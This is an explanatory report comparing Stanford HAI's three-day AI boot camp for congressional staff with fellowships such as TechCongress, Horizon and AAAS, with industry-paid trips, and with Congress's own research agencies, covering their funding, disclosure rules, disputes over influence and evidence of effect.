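# Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI compared with other ways the US Congress learns about AI

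## What the Stanford boot camp teaches, to whom and at whose expense

The Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a three-day course for US congressional staff. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), part of Stanford University in California, has run it every August since 2022. Each year about 25 to 30 staffers, split almost evenly between the two parties, travel from Washington for the course, and Stanford pays for the trip. Professors, executives and former officials speak to them about topics including chips, schools, hospitals and espionage.

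Members of Congress vote on everything from farm subsidies to missiles, and they rely on permanent staff, employed by members and committees, to draft bills, write briefings and advise on votes. The staff are generalists too. One adviser in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the latest camp, covers AI for her House member along with energy, environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. Someone in that job has little time to study how language models work, and many outside organizations would like to explain it. The TechCongress and Horizon fellowships place specialists in congressional offices. Congress also has two research agencies of its own, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, and informal AI caucuses. In 2023 the Senate held a series of AI Insight Forums. Stanford's camp teaches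 the generalist staff for three days, after which they return to their jobs.

### From cyber security to AI

Stanford's first congressional boot camp taught computer security. Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Russell Wald founded it in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the booklet for the first AI edition. The original ambition was modest. Wald, now HAI's executive director, told VentureBeat in 2023 that someone on the Intelligence Committee had said moving staff from a three to a five, on a scale of ten, would be a service to the nation.

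The AI boot camp dates from 2022, but it had a forerunner in 2019, when the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford, ran a joint camp on "Cyber & AI". Stanford HAI's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* also concerns a camp on both subjects. This forerunner probably explains why Stanford HAI (2023), in an article on that summer's course, dated the launch to 2019, with 24 attendees. The article's total of 76 participants fits 24 people in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. But the staffers who travelled in August 2022 wrote in their filings that they had attended the "inaugural" boot camp on AI, according to *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*, a record from LegiStorm, a firm that compiles data on Congress. In 2026, HAI described the camp as being in its fifth year, which fits a 2022 start.

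### Who gets a place

HAI wants mid- to senior-level staff with a keen interest in technology policy. It does not accept congressional fellows, who work in an office for a fixed period, usually a year, and are paid by an outside organisation. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) says this is because the course is designed for permanent staff. The rule saves seats for people who are likely to stay in Congress, but it also excludes the AI specialists whom TechCongress and Horizon place there. It stops applying when a fellowship ends. Charlie Mlcek, who appears in the 2026 booklet, was an AI policy fellow with a House committee before he became an aide to Representative Bob Latta.

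Hundreds of people applied for 28 places in 2023, according to a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku, quoted at length in the newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). Wald told VentureBeat that HAI looks for a mix of race, gender, party and chamber, and would not want a room full of people from the Senate Intelligence Committee. LegiStorm (2024) counted participants in the first three camps using the lists in travel disclosures. The later figures below come from HAI's own lists.

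| Year | Staffers | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 |
| 2025 | 15 listed for the House; no Senate figure | – | – |
| 2026 | 24 listed | 11 | 10 |

The figure of 32 for 2023 is higher than the 28 HAI reported, and neither source explains the gap. Participant lists do not always show who travelled. The House list of 15 names for 2025, which comes with Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), has a file date six weeks before the trip. It omits Monica Luna Navarrete, who appears in the completed House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for a group of eight travellers, and Terry Allen, for whom Stanford University (2025) filed another form. The 24 biographies in the 2026 booklet are therefore best read as those of the people HAI expected to attend. Fourteen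 of these people worked in the House and ten in the Senate. Three were committee staff whose biographies give no party.

On the ethics form, HAI justifies every House invitation by saying that the invitee has "jurisdictional oversight" of AI. It reads the phrase broadly enough to cover both people who draft AI bills and people for whom AI is one of many subjects. The 2025 list includes three people from the House science committee, but also the executive director of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus and an aide on veterans' affairs. The 2026 booklet lists a health specialist, an energy adviser and Will Burns, who works for Representative Jay Obernolte on a national framework for AI, including whether federal law should override state laws.

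### Three days on campus

On the 2026 agenda, James Landay, HAI's director, opens Monday with the case for "human-centered" AI, which means bringing social scientists, doctors, lawyers and ordinary users into a project early. Hour-long sessions follow on training data, chips, "safe and robust" AI and governance, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives a dinner talk about work.

Tuesday's sessions cover the uses of AI in health care, robots, classrooms and government agencies. The four o'clock session is about business, with Sarah Guo of the venture capital firm Conviction, Matt Perault of the investor Andreessen Horowitz and Andy Song of Google DeepMind. At the keynote dinner that night, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appears on stage with Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who heads the Hoover Institution.

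Wednesday starts with a visit to SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford. Later sessions cover AI in science, electricity demand, espionage and national security, old laws and new technology, and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The camp ends with a conversation between Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet.

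The fifteen sessions, most of them an hour long, are not technical training. Wald told VentureBeat that courses in which staffers get out their laptops and build a model are counterproductive, and that he would rather they learned what the technology can and cannot do. But the camp now covers less of the basics. From 2022 to 2025, every camp included a primer by the computer scientist Peter Norvig on neural networks and other fundamentals. The first three also had a talk on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The 2026 camp has neither.

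Only one exercise required participants to decide something, and it is no longer on the agenda. The syllabus from Stanford HAI (2023) includes a three-hour simulation on the last day, in which staffers act as the National Security Council during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and consider whether to deploy AI. The 2024 agenda includes it too. The 2025 course description still mentioned the simulation, apparently because the text was left over from earlier years, but it was not on that year's timetable and is not on the 2026 agenda. A panel on intelligence and strategic competition covers some of the same topics.

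The themes of the keynote dinners have also shifted. From 2022 to 2024 the theme was democracy and the dangers of disinformation and authoritarian surveillance. In 2025 it was open innovation amid global competition, and in 2026 it was "The New American Industrial Era". The session on climate has become a session on how to power AI, and the session on deepfakes, which ran in some form for four years, is no longer offered.

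Companies have taken part in every camp. In 2023 the speakers included James Manyika of Google, Chloé Bakalar of Meta and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2025 they included Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Alice Friend of Google, and Perault. Outsiders can judge these speakers' sessions better than the rest of the camp. HAI told participants in 2023 that it would not record discussions or invite reporters to the daytime panels. It also said that everything except the industry session and the keynote dinner was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not who said it. HAI has since put videos of the 2025 business panel and keynote online. Outsiders have to rely mostly on the agendas to learn what the professors taught.

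### Who pays

Stanford spends somewhat less than $2,000 per staffer on travel, lodging and food. Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) lists $1,728.40 for one staffer: $626.50 for the flight, $735 for three hotel nights, $249 for meals and $117.90 for ground transport. A filing from 2025 lists $1,702.43, and the group of eight that year cost $1,525.02 each, mainly because their flights were cheaper. The first camp cost more, at $51,349 for 24 people, or about $2,140 each. If Stanford spent the same on everyone in 2024, the total was about $47,000, excluding any spending on speakers, meeting rooms and HAI's own employees, which the form does not cover.

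Trips like this count as sponsored travel. A private body pays, an ethics committee approves the trip beforehand, and the traveller discloses it afterwards, in the House within 15 days of returning. On the House form, a sponsor identifies itself as a university, a body that employs no registered lobbyist or foreign agent, or a body that does employ one. Sponsors in the last group may pay only for trips to one-day events, and the lobbyist may play no more than a trivial part in the planning. They may offer one night's lodging, or two if they explain why. These limits on length don't apply to universities, which also need not say whether they employ lobbyists. Stanford can therefore run a three-day boot camp, while a technology company with a lobbyist would be limited to a one-day event.

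The trip is also limited to 72 hours, and HAI has used all of them. In 2023 it apologised to participants for not paying their taxi fares to Dulles airport, because paying would have started the 72 hours too early.

The source of Stanford's own money for the camp is harder to establish. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a brief summary of what appears to be Tiku's report in the Post, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, as the main funder in 2023. It also includes Wald's statement that his division takes no corporate money. This account is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. The official papers name only Stanford. The House Committee on Ethics (2023) approved one staffer's trip that year as sponsored by Stanford University, and HAI's forms for 2024 and 2025 list the university as the sole sponsor. In 2024 HAI also appears to have ticked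 the box for sponsors that have taken no outside funds "intended directly or indirectly to finance any aspect of the trip".

The reports of the foundation's money and the sole-sponsor declarations can all be true, because they concern different years and a grant for an institute's teaching need not pay for flights. Nothing in the filings points to wrongdoing. The filings for the later years name no additional donor, and the letter that opens the 2026 booklet thanks speakers and staff but no funder. The disclosures therefore show who paid for the flights but very little about who funds that sponsor.

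### What counts as risk

The session "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" treats safety as an engineer would, where a machine has a defined job and must not fail at it. Its description, which has hardly changed since 2023, gives driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples. It lists biased inputs, changing conditions and decisions that nobody can explain as the difficulties, and the policy question is how much risk a developer should accept for the sake of efficiency. Mykel Kochenderfer, who has spoken at the session every year, used to work on collision avoidance for aircraft.

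Harms that AI systems already cause come up throughout the programme: bias and privacy in the data session, children's data in the session on schools, and faulty evaluation of devices in the session on medicine. No session description from 2023 to 2026 names catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. The closest is the description of the session on agents, which lists "delegation of control" as a concern alongside job disruption and weak security. The governance panel may go further in practice, though the agenda doesn't show what its speakers said. The panel covers government institutes that evaluate AI models, and one of its speakers, the political theorist Rob Reich, advised the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025.

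HAI's leaders do not raise the subject in their letters to participants either. In 2022 Li and her co-director John Etchemendy predicted a transformation more profound than any before it, then listed topics such as disinformation, competition with China and bias. The 2026 letter, from Landay, Li and Wald, is about urgency, American leadership and the public interest. Some of the audience might have wanted more on the subject. In the 2026 booklet, the biography of Daniel Park, an adviser to Senator Josh Hawley, lists AI alignment and control as a particular interest.

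In the 2026 letter, the conveners argue for sustained investment in academic research. They say that decades of publicly funded, curiosity-driven work led to today's leading systems, and that the country needs to preserve the research base if AI is to serve the public. The case is respectable, and Stanford would gain if Congress accepted it. The 24 people in the booklet include one from each chamber's appropriations committee, where Congress decides such spending. Wald has said that HAI is not trying to tell staffers what to do, but it comes close to doing so on research money.

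### How near to industry

Tiku complained in 2023 that the camp, though an academic event, was "inextricably tied to industry". She pointed to Li's past work for Google Cloud and seat on Twitter's board, to the speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and to HAI's donors. These include Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, whose start-up Inflection AI had released a chatbot that May. One of HAI's leaders replied that the event was not meant to advocate a particular policy. Wald told VentureBeat that a company like Microsoft ultimately wants products that sell, whereas a university teaches and can look at AI from many disciplines.

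The 2026 agenda offers some support for both sides. Of its 39 speakers, not counting moderators and the staff welcome, only four have their main job at a technology company or an investment firm, though one of them had the keynote dinner slot. Several of the professors also have business roles. Li runs a company, World Labs. Hennessy chairs Alphabet, Rice sits on the board of the software firm C3.ai, and the engineer Philip Wong is an advisory chief scientist at TSMC, the largest contract maker of chips. The business panel consisted of two investors and a Google DeepMind executive. Its moderator manages HAI's research partnerships with industry, whereas the 2023 moderator was Reich, whose field is ethics. None of this shows that anyone changed the teaching to suit a company, but it does make the distinction between a university and a product lab less clear than Wald suggests.

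### What the staffers take home

There is little evidence of the boot camp's effect. Stanford HAI's 2023 article quotes a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee who left with a more nuanced view of AI's potential and risks. It also mentions a participant from the first year who joined President Biden's cabinet, and others who took leading posts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. VentureBeat took the cabinet member to be Katherine Tai, the trade representative, who would have attended in 2019, before the AI course proper existed. These careers are also weak evidence because a camp that selects promising staffers will have successful alumni regardless of what it teaches.

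Demand is better documented. Applications rose by 40% in 2023, and some offices have sent staff more than once. Representative Dan Crenshaw's office sent people in 2022 and 2024, and the office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, appears on the lists for 2024 and 2025. That suggests staffers find the trip worth three days of their recess, but it doesn't show that they learn from it. HAI's articles report no test of knowledge before and after the course, and no comparison with the hundreds of applicants HAI turned down, who could serve as a control group. They also don't trace any bill or amendment to the camp.

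### Other courses, other hosts

According to LegiStorm (2024), all 24 privately paid congressional trips with AI as a stated purpose in 2022 were to the Stanford camp. There were about 80 such trips in 2023 and already 89 by July 2024. Spending rose faster, to nearly $500,000 by July 2024, over $350,000 more than in all of 2023. The average trip cost around $5,500, up from less than $1,900 the year before. Some of the trips went to Ireland and Italy. Sponsors by then included the Recording Industry Association of America and Microsoft.

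Other universities have chosen a cheaper format. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that Johns Hopkins taught about 50 staffers in Washington on one Friday in July 2024, and that Princeton held sessions for Congress and federal agencies that May and June. Johns Hopkins reached nearly twice as many people in a day as Stanford did in three. Wald refuses to move his camp to Washington because, he says, a child's cold or something else in daily life will always get in the way there, while people who board a plane have committed themselves.

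Companies and their trade groups also offer trips. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) describes conferences and tours that staffers went on with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX during the August 2025 recess. The following year, some of the staff drafting a federal AI bill visited technology companies on a trip that industry paid for, according to Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). The sponsor's parent organisation was the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for a federal law that would override state AI laws, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary. The council praised the draft bill soon after its release. The lobbyist question on the House travel form concerns the sponsor and does not mention a parent organisation.

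## Fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices

Stanford's boot camp teaches people who already work for Congress, whereas fellowship programmes temporarily place technology specialists in congressional offices, where they learn how Congress works. The fellowship model is much older than the current interest in AI. According to Lawfare's *Solving the Tech Deficit on Capitol Hill*, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has sent doctors, nurses and hospital administrators to Congress since 1973, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began sending PhDs the same year.

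Some courses for existing staff are also called fellowships. Georgetown University runs one (McCourt School, *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*), and the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI course for conservatives, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. These courses are more like Stanford's camp than the placement fellowships are, because participants keep their jobs and salaries.

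### From application to desk

TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. Applicants send two essays, a technology policy memo, and a résumé without their name or photograph, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Reviewers read the first round without knowing the applicants' identities, then interview candidates for 20 minutes. If that goes well, candidates have a second interview of 45 minutes. The process takes eight to ten weeks.

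New TechCongress fellows arrive in Washington in January and spend three weeks learning about floor procedure, committees, memos and oversight letters. They also visit academics, civil society groups and technology companies. Then they look for a congressional office to work in. TechCongress arranges meetings and uses its contacts, but the fellows do most of the searching. TechCongress says every fellow has found a place. Fellows then work much like other staff, reading bills, meeting interest groups, advising colleagues and sometimes helping to organise a hearing.

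Early-career fellows, who have two to six years' experience, get $6,500 a month from January to October, plus up to $425 a month towards health insurance and $500 for professional clothes, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. The stipend alone totals $65,000, more than thirty times what Stanford spends on one staffer's trip.

The legal basis for these fellowships is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people working on Capitol Hill or in federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Fellows must follow House and Senate ethics rules. TechCongress also makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of their partners and dependents.

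### TechCongress and its donors

As legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, Travis Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cyber security bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions and ended up asking a big technology company (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). After this experience he founded TechCongress, which he modelled on the Robert Wood Johnson fellowship (Roll Call, 2026, *Trading startups for statutes*).

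TechCongress' first money came from the technology industry, through Reid Hoffman, who is also an HAI donor. Moore has since cut those ties. TechCongress' rules, listed in its *About Us*, bar corporate money, cap any single funder's share of the budget at 25%, and give funders no say over who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. Republican and Democratic offices have received equal numbers of fellows in recent years.

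Most of TechCongress's known donors are large foundations. Moore named Knight and Ford in 2023. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists grants of $450,000 each in 2023 and 2026, and the Hewlett Foundation has given general operating support. A less expected donor is Horizon, which runs the other main technology fellowship. Impala's profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. In January 2026 the two groups' fellows toured Capitol Hill together, and both groups attended the event on the 29th at which TechCongress introduced its new cohort to congressional offices, as photographs published by TechCongress (2026) show.

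That cohort had 16 members, up from 14 in 2025 but short of the 20 that TechCongress (2025) had hoped to recruit for 2026. Roll Call reported that February that the programme had had 140 fellows since it began, which roughly fits TechCongress's own figure of 130 before the new fellows arrived.

AI is only one of their subjects. Moore told Bordelon that it is "a red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI or cryptocurrency, and the organisation now also recruits people who know about energy, scientific research or the delivery of public benefits. At the 2026 orientation, former fellows presented two case studies of legislation they had supported, on algorithmic accountability and data privacy, both of which concern present harms.

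TechCongress ran one programme purely on AI, but it placed people in federal agencies rather than in Congress. In 2024 it recruited experienced technologists to spend a year helping to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. TechCongress announced the programme as an AI Safety Fellowship with a stipend of $190,000 a year, and said it would not repeat it. A later description, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, mentions threat assessments, tests of what AI models can do and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This work is closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the congressional programme, although the stated aim was to address "present risks and potential harms".

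### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is more specialised than TechCongress. It recruits experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and funds them for up to two years in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. The programme began as the Technology Policy Fellowship of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The first class had 15 fellows. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

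Horizon trains fellows before matching them with an office. The 2026 cohort's timetable, reprinted by Opportunity Desk (2025), began with part-time remote training from January to March, designed to fit around a job. The fellows learned how the federal government works, practised writing memos and studied policy debates about AI and biosecurity, then met dozens of experts over a weekend in Washington. In April and May Horizon introduced them to possible hosts. Most fellows get several offers to choose from.

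Congress probably takes a minority of Horizon's fellows. The 2025 Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. At the time, Horizon advertised a network of more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Other fellows had gone to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, and think tanks such as RAND and the Heritage Foundation.

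Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, did not answer when Politico asked in 2023 what share of the money his original patron still provided. Tax filings partly show how much comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* total about $30.1 million for 2022 to 2024. About 40% of this came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which gave $11.8 million in 2023, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave $100,000 in 2022.

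The real share may be much higher, because another 59% came through donor-advised funds, accounts at large charities such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor puts money in and recommends where it should go, and the filing lists the charity instead of the donor. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort, but no grant of that size appears under its name. Either the money passed through one of these accounts or Open Philanthropy paid the first fellows itself.

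### Whose concerns the fellows bring

In October 2023, Politico argued that Open Philanthropy, which has long worked on catastrophic risk from AI, was using Horizon to promote that concern in the offices writing AI law. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at one of the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums that September.

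Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who was on the governance panel at Stanford's 2026 camp, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to benefit. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that might benefit their backers.

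The argument about money is weaker. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the biggest companies most and spare start-ups. Many experts dispute this, but Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it looked "like picking winners". It therefore seems unlikely that Horizon's fellows were there to get Anthropic a licence.

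The concern about ideas is more serious. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The same document promised ideological diversity and said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The wording about catastrophic risks was gone from Horizon's website by 2023. It suggests that the founders hoped for like-minded applicants at first, but it is weak evidence about later cohorts.

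Critics also complained of secrecy. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, put it better. He thought that paying through Horizon hid where the fellows came from, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group setting up a foundation to supply offices with foreign policy experts.

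The fellows' known work is more ordinary than the dispute suggests. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductors and research. Young's office said his fellow was a biosecurity specialist who had little part in AI policy. Heinrich's spokesman said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Politico did not trace any particular provision of a bill to a Horizon fellow.

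The dispute resumed in 2025, this time over chips. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Horizon's own profiles describe a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls", and another at the Commerce Department's export bureau studying how such controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks's office had a Horizon fellow while it was working with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which aims to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped.

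Many people in effective altruism, the movement closest to Open Philanthropy, favour export controls on chips, but so do national security hawks who have never worried about AI escaping human control. A Republican senator would probably be suspicious of China without a fellow's influence. Horizon told the Examiner that host organisations decide what fellows work on. A person close to the institute said that some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

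None of the reporting shows that Horizon or its donors gave a fellow instructions, but they could influence an office's work without doing so. Horizon chooses which kinds of experts to offer for free, and it offers experts in AI and biosecurity. An office with a free biosecurity specialist, but no free specialist in biased hiring software, will probably do more about biosecurity.

### The cohort that AI companies helped pay for

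Two months after the Horizon story, Bordelon described a fellowship whose problem was instead its funding from technology companies. AAAS had added six AI specialists to its long-running congressional programme, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon, which Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Horizon has therefore helped fund both of the other programmes described here.

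The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive as well as OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate then under way. He also wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had a panel interview on 15 August, received an offer on the 18th and flew to Washington on the 30th (Wagstaff, 2025, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*).

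Five of the six fellows had PhDs, and two had worked for big technology companies. They went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. AAAS said the companies had no influence over which fellows were selected or which offices they joined, and four of the five companies told Bordelon the same. Stretton was not satisfied, and said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed to the industry's long record of using its money to gain an unfair advantage.

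Wagstaff's slides give a rare account of how one of these fellows turned an idea into a bill. She drew up a list of possible AI laws, and Kelly chose from it. One would create a public campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do, how to protect their data and how to avoid deception. Wagstaff needed a Republican to co-lead the bill. Some offices declined because Kelly was not on the Commerce Committee or they preferred another AI topic, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Rounds agreed, and the two senators introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act in July 2024.

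The bill went no further in that Congress. In May 2025, Kelly, Rounds, Young and Brian Schatz introduced a new version, merged with a similar bill. It dropped the national strategy, set the campaign to run for five years, and appropriated no funds. In July 2025, it was awaiting action by the Commerce Committee.

An AI company would have little reason to object to such a bill, since it teaches customers to be careful and requires nothing of developers, and a critic could fairly call it the sort of law the industry likes. But Serena Booth, another of the six, later published a paper arguing for strong consumer protection as a defence for AI safety, which one would not expect from someone acting for the companies.

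### Newer sponsors

Companies still fund some congressional fellowships. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in 2023 whose posts were "presented by" Google and Facebook. In January 2026 a nonprofit called the American Innovation Project launched a fellowship funded by Andreessen Horowitz and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Catenaa's *American Innovation Project Launches Crypto Fellowship for Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that recent graduates will take an online course covering crypto, AI, biotechnology and defence, and then spend a year in congressional offices on the House Financial Services and Agriculture committees. Because Congress is moving towards regulating crypto, this fellowship closely resembles Stretton's example of banks paying for banking staff. TechCongress would reject most of these fellows as too inexperienced, since it does not take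 people straight from a bachelor's degree.

Stanford HAI also places people in congressional offices, although it bars fellows from its boot camp. One of the 12 students in a recent class of its fellowship spent the summer with the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen put a public alternative, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, into the 2020 defence authorisation bill, with the Defense Department and Congress as joint sponsors. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore told members that the fellowship copied his model and would bring its first full cohort of science and engineering graduates to Capitol Hill that autumn.

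### What fellows achieve, and who stays

The longest list of achievements comes from TechCongress itself. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies and to organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. Elsewhere the organisation mentions support for a 2023 bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that would make companies assess the effects of their AI systems. The fellows were clearly close to important work, but it is unclear how much of it would have happened without them. TechCongress tells applicants that a fellow rarely gets a bill passed, and it judges success more by what fellows learn and where they go next.

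TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows (27%) had moved into full-time congressional jobs by the end of 2025. The organisation also claims that over two-thirds stay in the "public sector", but it tells applicants that about a third stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in policy roles. These figures agree only if civil society groups and think tanks count as the public sector.

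Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third managed to, which he blamed on tight staff budgets. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, objects that most technology fellows leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. He asked Transformer in 2026 why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

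Five of the 14 fellows in the class of 2025 stayed, a slightly higher share than average. Connor Sandagata now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Rahul Hebbar handles export controls on new technologies for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Former fellows also attend the Stanford boot camp once they have permanent jobs. The booklet for the 2026 boot camp includes two among its 24 participants. One is Joel Burke, Rounds's AI policy adviser, whom TechCongress lists among its alumni, though his biography in the booklet does not mention the fellowship. The other is Charlie Mlcek, the former House committee fellow, whose biography does not name the organisation that sponsored him.

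Sydney Hess, who is also in the booklet, was a legislative aide to Mark Kelly when Wagstaff was drafting the AI literacy bill. Wagstaff's slides include a thank-you to Hess for her help. Wagstaff has since returned to Oregon State University, while Hess still works for Kelly and now covers AI, space, banking, immigration and appropriations.

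## Congress's own research agencies and AI caucuses

Boot camps and fellowships supply expertise that Congress once had on staff. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give members early notice of a technology's probable benefits and harms. Over two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (last updated in 2020).

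The members who argued for OTA wanted advice independent of the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money. Moran (2026) makes a similar complaint about technology companies in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Six of the largest together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran wants Congress to rebuild OTA.

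Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Moran blames conservative hostility to independent expertise, but critics at the time complained that OTA's reports took too long for the legislative calendar, cost too much, sometimes showed bias and served only a narrow group of members. Their main complaint was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. The Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could probably take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the closure was still a proposal.

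After a gap, most of the assessment work went to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress began building up GAO's capacity in 2002, and the agency had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year GAO opened a science and technology office, with plans to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Congress never repealed the law behind OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act included no money for it.

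### Asking the Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress and works for every member and committee. A staffer sends a question with a deadline, and an analyst replies, sometimes with a fully cited memo. If there isn't time for a memo, CRS may phone the staffer, ask what the member urgently needs to know, and answer that. CRS director Karen Donfried described this process at a June 2026 hearing, excerpted in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. She also promised members that "no one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS."

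This makes CRS a safe place to ask a basic question about AI or test an idea before a member commits to it. It also means outsiders cannot judge most of what CRS tells offices about AI, though its general reports are public.

Those reports set out the arguments and options but do not recommend one, because CRS promises to be nonpartisan and objective towards members who disagree. CRS's history of OTA, for example, gives both the praise for the office and the complaints about it, and attributes them to the people who made them. It then lists what Congress could do: fund OTA again, amend its statute, expand GAO or CRS, commission more studies from the National Academies, or leave things alone. It does not argue for expanding CRS, although that would have meant more work and probably more money for the agency.

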